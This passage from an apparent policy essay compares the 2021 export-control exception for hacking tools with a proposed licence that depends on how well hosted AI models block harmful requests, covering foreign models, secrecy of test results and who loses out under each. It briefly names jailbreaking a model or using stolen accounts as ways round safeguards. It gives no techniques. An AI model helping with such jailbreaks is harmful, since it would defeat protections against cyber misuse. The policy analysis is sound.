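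Foreign developers don't have to adopt these safeguards. Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign the accord, and no American legal duty would change a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server in another country. A US law could cover foreign companies that sell hosted models to American customers and American cloud companies that host foreign models, as the European act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU. Neither such a law nor an American export control could cover private downloads. This gap limits what safeguards can achieve, but it doesn't give officials a reason to prefer an export licence.

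*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Better tests wouldn't solve this problem. Some secrecy is justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But officials could publish the criteria, the overall results and the reasons for a restriction while keeping the attack prompts secret.

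### Safeguards compared with the 2021 exception

If Congress settled whether using a hosted model is an export, and BIS then offered a licence to any host whose safeguards passed its tests, the licence would depend on the host's safeguards. License Exception ACE, the 2021 exception for hacking tools, instead depends on who receives a tool and for what purpose.

| | License Exception ACE | A licence conditioned on safeguards |
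|---|---|---|
| What decides the case | The recipient, the country and the purpose | How well the host blocks harmful requests |
| When someone checks | Before the item leaves | Before release and during use |
| Who is most likely to lose out | Defenders in the excluded countries | Penetration testers everywhere |
| How an attacker gets through | By lying to the exporter, or getting a copy from a customer | By jailbreaking the model or using a stolen account |
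| What the government must do | Write the rules and punish breaches | Also test each model and keep testing it |

A German penetration tester would do better under ACE, which lets exporters send exploit tools to most private users in Germany without a licence. Under the safeguards licence, the public model would refuse the tester's request. A programmer in Vietnam, which is in one of the restricted country groups, would do better under the safeguards licence, because they could use the model to repair a router's login page without first showing that the work fits one of ACE's exemptions.

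The two approaches can work together. Regulators could require safeguards before a model such as Fable 5 is offered to the general public, and use ACE's questions about recipient and purpose to decide who gets a version such as Mythos 5. Officials chose Mythos 5's users roughly that way in June. But ACE is much cheaper for the government to run because exporters apply it themselves, whereas the safeguards licence would require BIS to have testers who can keep up with several major model releases a month.
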